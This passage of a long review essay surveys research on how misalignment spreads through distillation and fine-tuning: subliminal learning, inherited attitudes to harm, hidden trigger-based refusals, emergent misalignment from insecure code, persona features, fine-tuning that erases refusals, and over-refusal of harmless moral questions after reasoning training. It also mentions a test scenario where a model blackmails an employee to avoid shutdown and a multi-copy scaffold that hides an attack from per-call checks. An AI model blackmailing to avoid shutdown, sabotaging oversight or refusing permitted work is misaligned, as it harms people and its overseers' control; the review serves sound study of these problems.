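In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on the way researchers usually fine-tune open models. LoRA is a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the model uses

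W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow tables, r is their width (called the rank), and α controls the size of the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks. As the rank increased, the effect typically grew, peaked and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

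The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often students of wolf-loving teachers mentioned wolves. Before training, the model mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default (rank 32) | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
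| The same, naming ChatGPT and OpenAI (rank 8) | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

With the same weights, the student in the second row mentions wolves almost always or almost never, depending on one line of text. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Most of the preference remained when they applied the trained addition only while the network processed that word, and the preference disappeared when they applied the addition everywhere else.

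These are good reasons not to treat subliminal learning as a dependable channel, but the evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works. The digit network learned without LoRA, and the theorem also applies when all the weights are free to change. The disappearance of a measurable effect after thousands of steps does not contradict the theorem.

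The student may also acquire a different preference from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one favorite from a set of 30 colors, cities and animals, and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. A teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. All the students began as copies of their teachers, so even under the most favorable conditions, the claim that "the student inherits the teacher's preference" is often only roughly true.

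### Correct answers from careful and careless teachers

Companies that distill models often train the student on a stronger model's answers to useful questions, and rarely on random numbers. The student and teacher may come from different developers. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to students under these conditions.

Researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short stories, each ending with a decision. One version learned to continue the stories by accepting harm to people for the sake of a goal, and the other by avoiding the harm. The versions differed clearly on ManagerBench, which tests whether a model acting as a manager chooses its operational goal or human safety. In one scenario, new delivery routes would halve delivery times but create a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The two versions performed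 about equally well on knowledge questions and complied with harmful requests at about the same rate.

Both teachers then answered questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The students therefore learned from the same questions, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

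| Model | Harm-accepting teacher or its student | Harm-avoiding teacher or its student | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B (student) | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The Granite result matters more than the Qwen2.5-7B result because IBM developed Granite separately, while Qwen2.5-7B is an older model from the teacher's line. The Granite students still ended up about three-quarters as far apart as the teachers. A third student, Mistral's Ministral-8B, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

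The students of the harm-avoiding teacher were less willing to pursue their goal even when only property was at stake. Better risk judgment alone would not explain this, so Tang and Yen describe the change as a shift in the trade-off between safety and results.

The students of the different teachers showed no consistent order on two standard tests of harmful requests. The teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on, and the result is little evidence that refusals are harder to transmit than attitudes to risk.

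A second pair of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, influenced their students less. The Ministral-8B students differed less than they had with the Qwen teachers, and the Granite students barely differed. The Mistral teachers were 27 points apart in harm avoidance, so the weak result is probably not due to a lack of contrast between them. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause.

### Two percent of the tokens

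To find out what transmitted the difference, Tang and Yen gave both Qwen teachers the same partial answer at every position and checked whether they would choose the same next token. The teachers disagreed at about 2 percent of positions, often on ordinary words. They disagreed on 35 percent of the occurrences of "how" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and on none of those in the other teacher's.

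They then trained new students without learning from those positions. The gap between the Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen positions did not have this effect, and performance on new knowledge questions did not change significantly. These few tokens therefore carried much of the signal, but far from all of it.

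When another model paraphrased the answers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often, in every combination of rewriter and student. The difference was weaker but still present when the students wrote all the answers themselves and the teachers only scored them.

Cloud and colleagues argued that a signal with meaning should pass between unrelated models. By that reasoning, the answers in this experiment probably contained something that different models interpret in similar ways, such as a style of weighing options. Explanations in English can convey much more of this than lists of numbers can. Imprinting may therefore work differently from the effect in the owl experiment, even though researchers group them together.

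Later safety training reduced the inherited difference but did not remove it. Tang and Yen trained the Granite students to prefer safer answers over less safe ones. The student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 28 percent of the time before this training and 66 percent after, but a student of the unmodified Qwen3-32B reached 73 percent after the same training. Tang and Yen trained small additions to the students' weights, as LoRA does, and it would be useful to know whether the gap remains after full fine-tuning.

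### Political opinions pass more easily than hidden triggers

Preferences have also transferred from other teachers to students in different model families. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to side with one of two groups in American opinion surveys, such as Democrats or Republicans. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

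Small student models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI learned from these answers. When Liu and colleagues tested them on survey questions, all three leaned toward their teachers' groups. This held for every type of teacher and every set of questions, including those on topics that the teachers' own training had not covered. The effect varied in size and was smallest in the Alibaba student.

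Some properties transfer less readily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of teacher. One had trained on questions from a knowledge test. The other refused to answer requests that contained a secret trigger but otherwise behaved normally. The students came from the same model families as the teachers and trained on material unrelated to the test. They learned either from text the teacher had written or from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens.

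A student model can inherit a teacher's knowledge of a test even when it trains only on number sequences the teacher generated. A small Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent on a science test after training on numbers from a teacher that had been trained for the test, but fell to 47.4 percent with numbers from an ordinary teacher. On a harder test, GPQA Diamond, the first student's lead over the second was only 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, so the GPQA Diamond result could easily be chance.

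The hidden refusals transferred differently. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of requests containing the trigger. Students that learned from written text refused at most 5.5 percent of them, about as often as they had before training. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5 percent of them.

A teacher model's probabilities contain more information than text sampled from it. Suppose a teacher gives a refusal a 2 percent chance after some harmless request. A student trained on one sampled reply will usually get no evidence of this, while a student trained on the probabilities gets it every time. A student that copies the probabilities can therefore inherit a tendency that rarely appears in the teacher's text.

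The method of distillation therefore matters to a tester as well as the teacher does. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of the students' weights in the trigger experiments, so this kind of hidden inheritance does not depend on LoRA.

### When removed knowledge comes back

Distillation can also fail to pass on some of what the teacher model learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Current methods mostly hide the knowledge, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

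Lee and colleagues used harmless knowledge as a substitute. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a second model with the same architecture on English alone. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, shows what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages:

- One student started as the model that knew Korean.
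- The other started with random weights.

Both students matched the oracle almost exactly. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle did, and the student that started with random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. They got the same result in an arithmetic experiment, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

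So two models can give nearly the same probabilities on the tested text and still differ in what they could soon learn to do. This was also true of the two tiny networks with weights u and v. Lee and colleagues show that it happens in trained language models, where the difference can involve a whole language.

In practice no developer has a perfect oracle, so "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" also tests ordinary unlearning methods. It uses one to suppress a model's Korean, then trains a student with random weights to imitate that model. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only undergone suppression.

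Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise that only partly erases the old weights. If θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but required more training. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computing power.

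The results were less impressive on a more realistic test involving weapons-related knowledge. The method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B but also lowered its general knowledge scores by almost 5 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled the model on too little data.

These findings seem to conflict with subliminal learning, because distillation removes hidden properties in one case and passes them on in the other. The students' starting weights explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' most resistant students started from random weights, while the students that acquired a preference for owls began as copies of their teachers. Cloud and colleagues therefore warn that distillation may fail to remove unwanted properties when teacher and student have similar base models.

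Liu and colleagues found another case in which models with different training histories gave similar answers. They took Llama models that all ended up favoring Democratic answers and partly reversed the weight changes from the last stage of training. Models that had favored Democratic answers since the first stage then switched to the Republican answer on 1 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic one, compared with 59 percent for models that had first favored Republican answers. But when a prompt instructed the models to give the Republican answer, those that had favored Democratic answers throughout switched more often, on 14 percent of questions compared with 2 percent, so neither history made the preference more stable in general.

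### Do teacher and student share a disposition?

A teacher and its student are a case of multiple realization in Polger and Shapiro's strict sense only if they do the same thing by relevantly different means, and the difference in means does not change what they do.

In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a system prompt and the student's from altered weights, but the two may work in much the same way inside the network. Zhao and Zhong measured how a prompt about a favorite color or animal shifts a model's activations, then added a fraction of that shift to an unmodified model. The resulting changes in its answers resembled those that subliminal learning had produced in students, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 across twelve settings. The new weights seem to reproduce part of the prompt's effect on the activations. If so, the prompt and the training are two causes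 of the same internal state, and the experiment shows a weaker kind of variety than the philosophers had in mind.

The Granite students are a better case because they differ from Qwen3-32B in size, weights and developer, yet their rates of harm avoidance are within 5 points of their teachers'. This shows that a disposition can recur in very different weights. Similar rates do not show that teacher and student make the same choices in the same scenarios, and no one has yet shown that different mechanisms produce those choices. Teacher and student are both transformers that learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may weigh harm in the same way.

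As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether Lee and colleagues' students are alike depends on what we compare. The student that once knew Korean and the oracle produce similar outputs now, but they would behave differently after more training.

A student can acquire its teacher's attitude to harm without any of its teacher's weights, so "avoids harm" can't refer to just one set of weights. Someone who locates alignment in the weights has to accept this, but can still say that claims about removed knowledge need to be about particular weights. Lee and colleagues' results support that position.

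A defender of the behavioral view has to include future training among the conditions of some claims. "This model cannot help with weapons" may be true of a model on a company's own servers but false once an outsider has briefly fine-tuned it. The defender should also consider a model's ancestry. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from, since a student may have inherited traits that ordinary tests miss. But ancestry is only evidence of how a model will behave, because two models with identical weights would behave alike under the same conditions, whatever their histories.

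The functional view would explain these results well if teacher and student shared an internal state that weighs harm against other goals. Nobody has yet found such a state in both Qwen3-32B and its Granite students. Researchers could look for one with the methods used to locate refusal directions in 13 models. Until they find one, "harm-avoiding" describes only a pattern in the students' choices.

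The student whose love of wolves depended on a line in its system prompt supports making claims about whole deployed systems. The owl experiment is harder to reconcile with that approach. The teacher loved owls only because of its system prompt, but the student acquired the preference without ever receiving that prompt. Training had put a preference that came from one system's prompt into another model's weights, so a company that trains new models on its product's outputs cannot assume that the effects of the product's prompts will stay within the product.

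## What fine-tuning changes

Distillation gives a developer a second model to compare with the first, whereas fine-tuning changes the first model itself. The result might be a different model, to which earlier claims about alignment no longer apply, or the same model in another state, as ice is the same substance as water.

The question is hardest when a small change to the weights produces a large change in conduct. In 2025 Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and the models began to give harmful answers on other subjects too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 14 billion weights reached 40 percent misaligned answers while staying 99 percent coherent. In their smallest experiment, Turner and colleagues trained only a rank-1 LoRA addition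 to a single table of weights. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table, that means training 10,240 numbers and leaving about 99.8 percent of a 14-billion-weight model unchanged.

The four views of alignment treat such a model differently:

| What the claim is about | Is the fine-tuned model still the same thing? |
|---|---|
| Weights | No, if every file counts as its own model. Nearly, if closeness counts |
| Behavior | No for the questions it now answers badly, yes for the rest |
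| Functional organization | Yes, if training only made an existing internal state more active. No, if training built a new mechanism |
| Deployed system | Yes, if the product's filters stop the new bad answers. Otherwise users have a different product |

Only the functional answer depends on facts that can't be learned directly from the file or the replies. If fine-tuning just moves a model into another state, that state should already be available in the network before fine-tuning, and the model should be easy to return to its earlier state. Researchers have tested both predictions.

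### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They reported it in 2025 and again in 2026 under the name emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

According to Nadaf's summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A rate of emergent misalignment is therefore hard to interpret unless the questions are also reported.

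In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although the model had learned to write nearly the same code. The persona selection model would predict this because a teacher has a good reason to write insecure code and a helpful assistant does not.

The control does not work equally well in every model. When Nadaf repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B, versions trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. A finer measurement did find the expected difference. In 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on undisclosed flaws raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on the teaching material did. The effect was small and did not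 appear in the finished models' answers.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields other than insecure code, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment, as insecure code had. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model gave a user who needed money quickly a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct answers in the same fields had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned too, so the misalignment can't just be the loss of that training.

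Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written answers. They therefore suspect that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

### Features that stand for characters

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, tends to become active on text of a recognizable sort. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They narrowed these down as follows:

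1. They measured each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
2. They added each candidate direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

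The feature sometimes gave earlier warning than the misalignment test. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the test still found no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

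Restoring good behavior took little data. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time, from one ambiguous reply. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate to 0.5 percent. So few examples seem unlikely to have rebuilt good behavior from nothing, so most of what produced it had presumably survived the training on insecure code.

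On a wider set of tests, though, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model restored with health advice also kept writing more insecure code than the one restored with secure code. A company that repairs a model in this way can't simply reuse the claims it made about the original.

### The same state after different lessons

If fine-tuning on medicine and fine-tuning on finance both activate an existing state, the changes inside the two models should be similar. Soligo and colleagues found this similarity in 2025. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), the separately fine-tuned models in that study had similar directions associated with misalignment, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

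Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same components produce these directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each model they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001 (368 × (5/368)³).

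They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

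Nadaf tested whether the state exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf had an unaltered Qwen2.5-14B process the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. The differences for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped with one another hundreds of times more than random directions would.

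Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless directions to the unaltered model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, and nearly all the replies stayed coherent. This evidence favors explaining emergent misalignment as a change of state rather than a replacement.

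Of the experiments on the four changes, these best support a functional description. They identify a role (making the model write as a reckless or malicious speaker would), find states that already fill it before any harmful training, and make the model's conduct better or worse by changing those states. By contrast, when Nadaf blocked the same directions in the weight updates instead of the activations, the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the block).

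### Where the functional evidence stops

The three models that Haseeb and Tahir compared began as copies of one model, so their shared heads are not a case of multiple realization. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides broader support. It reports features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misaligned up to 62 percent of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal.

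The known states also leave much of the misalignment unexplained. When Nadaf removed the reckless directions after fine-tuning, only about a third of the misalignment went away. Removing them during training prevented the broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on. The intervention may have taken away the model's ability to represent any bad character.

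Weights can carry some of the same information. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of weights reduced emergent misalignment in every condition tested, and that deleting weights found with one subject often worked for another. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Copying the layers that process each token separately transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious requests as copying the attention layers. But adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so a block's effect depends on the rest of the network.

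*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that explanations such as personas rest on "subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internal representations. It instead explains the spread of misalignment by how similarly the base model already represents different inputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support, since a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Similarity between representations is still a fact about internal states, so if this account is right, it replaces the persona explanation but does not refute the functional view.

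### Tasks matter more than subjects

If a model had simply taken on a bad character, it should behave badly in everything it does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how evenly misalignment spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the twelve combinations, and tested every model on all twelve.

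Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring was usually most misaligned when tutoring, whatever the subject. Training on harmful advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

A defender of the persona account could point out that a bad character has less opportunity to do harm in a summary than in advice. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for a harmful but coherent answer produced more such answers. But opportunity can't be the full explanation, because on the same tutoring prompts, models trained on harmful tutoring did much worse than models trained on harmful critiques.

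The researchers repeated the experiment with a small network trained from scratch on invented sequences of symbols. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last item of a sequence, and they arbitrarily labeled one of them "misaligned." Training on that answer in one domain again affected the same task in other domains more than it affected other tasks. Nothing in the sequences represents a villainous persona, so the effects of narrow training can spread to other domains without one.

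The invented data do not explain why training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators, since that behavior spreads from one task to another. Personas may still account for this spread. Recovery also depended less on the specific task than misalignment did. Good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations removed nearly all the misalignment, whichever task had caused it. A claim that a fine-tuned model is misaligned should therefore name the tasks, while a claim that it has recovered may need less detail.

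### Harmless data and lost refusals

Before anyone had described emergent misalignment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. Recent experiments confirm that this can happen, but the outcome depends heavily on the training method.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on general instructions with no harmful content. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

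| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When all the weights were free to change, 25 training steps on a hundred examples were enough to undo most refusals. Other abilities suffered less, as Guo and colleagues stress, but Llama's score on a standard test of general knowledge still fell from 69 to 55 percent, so the training damaged more than the model's safety.

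Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to train four models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions for five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model became less safe on average.

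They also found that the safety measurements counted some losses of ability as losses of alignment. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and the program judging safety marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

The disagreement is not settled. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two models. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues had also trained on mathematics. It seems safe to conclude only that a refusal rate measured before fine-tuning does not carry over to the fine-tuned model, even when the new data are harmless.

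### The first few tokens of a reply

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples would affect refusals. One is "elasticity," a model's tendency to slip back toward its pre-trained state because pre-training used so much more data. The best-known explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins.

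*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase lowered that rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. This version had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

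To find where safety training had its effect, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions at each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(k) = Σₜ P_safe(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · ln [P_safe(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)],

where t ranges over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two options for the first token, and safety training raises the chance of a refusal from 10 to 99 percent. The divergence is then about 2.2. If at some later position the training changes a probability only from 28 to 30 percent, the divergence there is about 0.001. In the real models it was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

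Training allows this shortcut for two reasons. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so the examples don't include answers that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, they rarely contain the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it.

On this account, a small disturbance to the opening of a reply can change everything after it. The experiments by Guo and colleagues are consistent with this. In their fine-tuned Llama, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but a competing signal for compliance grew larger. After training on a hundred harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. Guo and colleagues also restored 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing by copying in the final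 layer's activations from the safe model. A high figure is unsurprising, because almost no computation comes after that layer. The refusal signal that survived in the layers before it is better evidence that fine-tuning had disconnected a refusal mechanism without erasing it.

The shallowness of a language model's alignment can change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and found that the model's suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 rose 2.7-fold. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm can become clearer as a harmful reply continues. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety training affects only style.

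### Side effects of reasoning training

Developers also fine-tune chat models to reason step by step. They want better results in mathematics and programming, and have no intention of changing how the model treats people. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models made in three ways: by training on written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. These are their averages under neutral instructions:

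| Measure | Chat models | Written-out reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Each method had different side effects. Training on written-out reasoning more than doubled toxicity but barely changed stereotyping under neutral instructions, while reinforcement learning nearly tripled stereotyping. To test privacy, Kini and colleagues gave the models personal details of five people, along with examples of refusing to reveal such information. The chat models still leaked details 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for models trained on written-out reasoning and 5.1 percent for distilled models.

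Kini and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from drift, which is how far a model's replies have moved from the chat model's, again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Written-out reasoning caused the most drift and some of the worst results. But drift does not fully predict harm. On the neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled model they measured had drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning (357 compared with 346), yet distilled models were much less toxic on average. The comparison is rough because they measured drift only in models with 1.5 billion weights and averaged toxicity over more models.

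In the distilled models, privacy improved while stereotyping doubled and refusals of harmless questions rose sixtyfold. If a single persona controlled all these tendencies, they should mostly have improved or worsened together. A developer who finds that toxicity has hardly changed after reasoning training has learned little about the model's other tendencies and would have to test each separately.

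## The deployed system as the thing that is aligned, and what scaffolding changes

A company can change what its product does without fine-tuning the model, by giving it new tools or dividing its work among several calls. On the fourth view of alignment, honesty and harmlessness are therefore properties of the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and filters. An argument about misuse supports this view, as does an engineering practice much older than language models.

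### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email never sees it. A model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

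Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology and disinformation. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about a person's purpose than any single request.

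The exceptions include material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A model can refuse to produce such material without further context.

### One robot in two buildings

According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers since about 1950 have started from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that could deliver the wrong dose, and worked back to the faults that might cause it. The hazards depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they approach.

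The engineers' conclusions go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. A standard for cars also allows engineers to analyze a component apart from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. An electric motor might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. The engineers have to analyze every possible use, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

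McDermid and colleagues also ask whether the concept of common mode failure, where several parts fail in the same way at the same time, could help assess AI guardrails. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests leads to a dangerous answer that gets past the filter. If the filter is built on the same model and has the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Testing the model and the filter separately would give the same results in both cases, so evaluators have to test them together.

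### From misuse to a system's own goals

O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to intervene, but it doesn't settle whether safety is a property of the model. Better brakes make roads safer, for example, but that doesn't make road safety a property of brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that training a model to refuse some requests is useful and still hold that safety is a property of the larger system.

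Their argument supports a weaker conclusion about alignment than about safety. A model that writes a polite deadline reminder at a stranger's request is probably doing what its developers want, even if the stranger is a criminal. The example shows that an aligned model can contribute to a crime, but not that the model's own tendencies depend on the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument applies "less strongly" to problems such as accidents and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task).

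When a system causes harm while pursuing its own goals, it often has the information that the phishing model lacked. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. A model that threatens to expose him has enough information to recognize the threat as blackmail.

A scaffold can take that information away again. Suppose an agent splits a task among several copies of a model. One copy finds out where a person works, another drafts a friendly email, and a third attaches a file. The system might carry out an attack that no copy could recognize from its own part of the task. The argument about missing context then applies to the system's own conduct, and testing individual model calls would not reveal the problem.

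Another, more direct reason to locate alignment in the deployed system is that the software around a model may change what the model tends to do. Researchers have started to test whether it does.

### Three scaffolds and 60,112 answers

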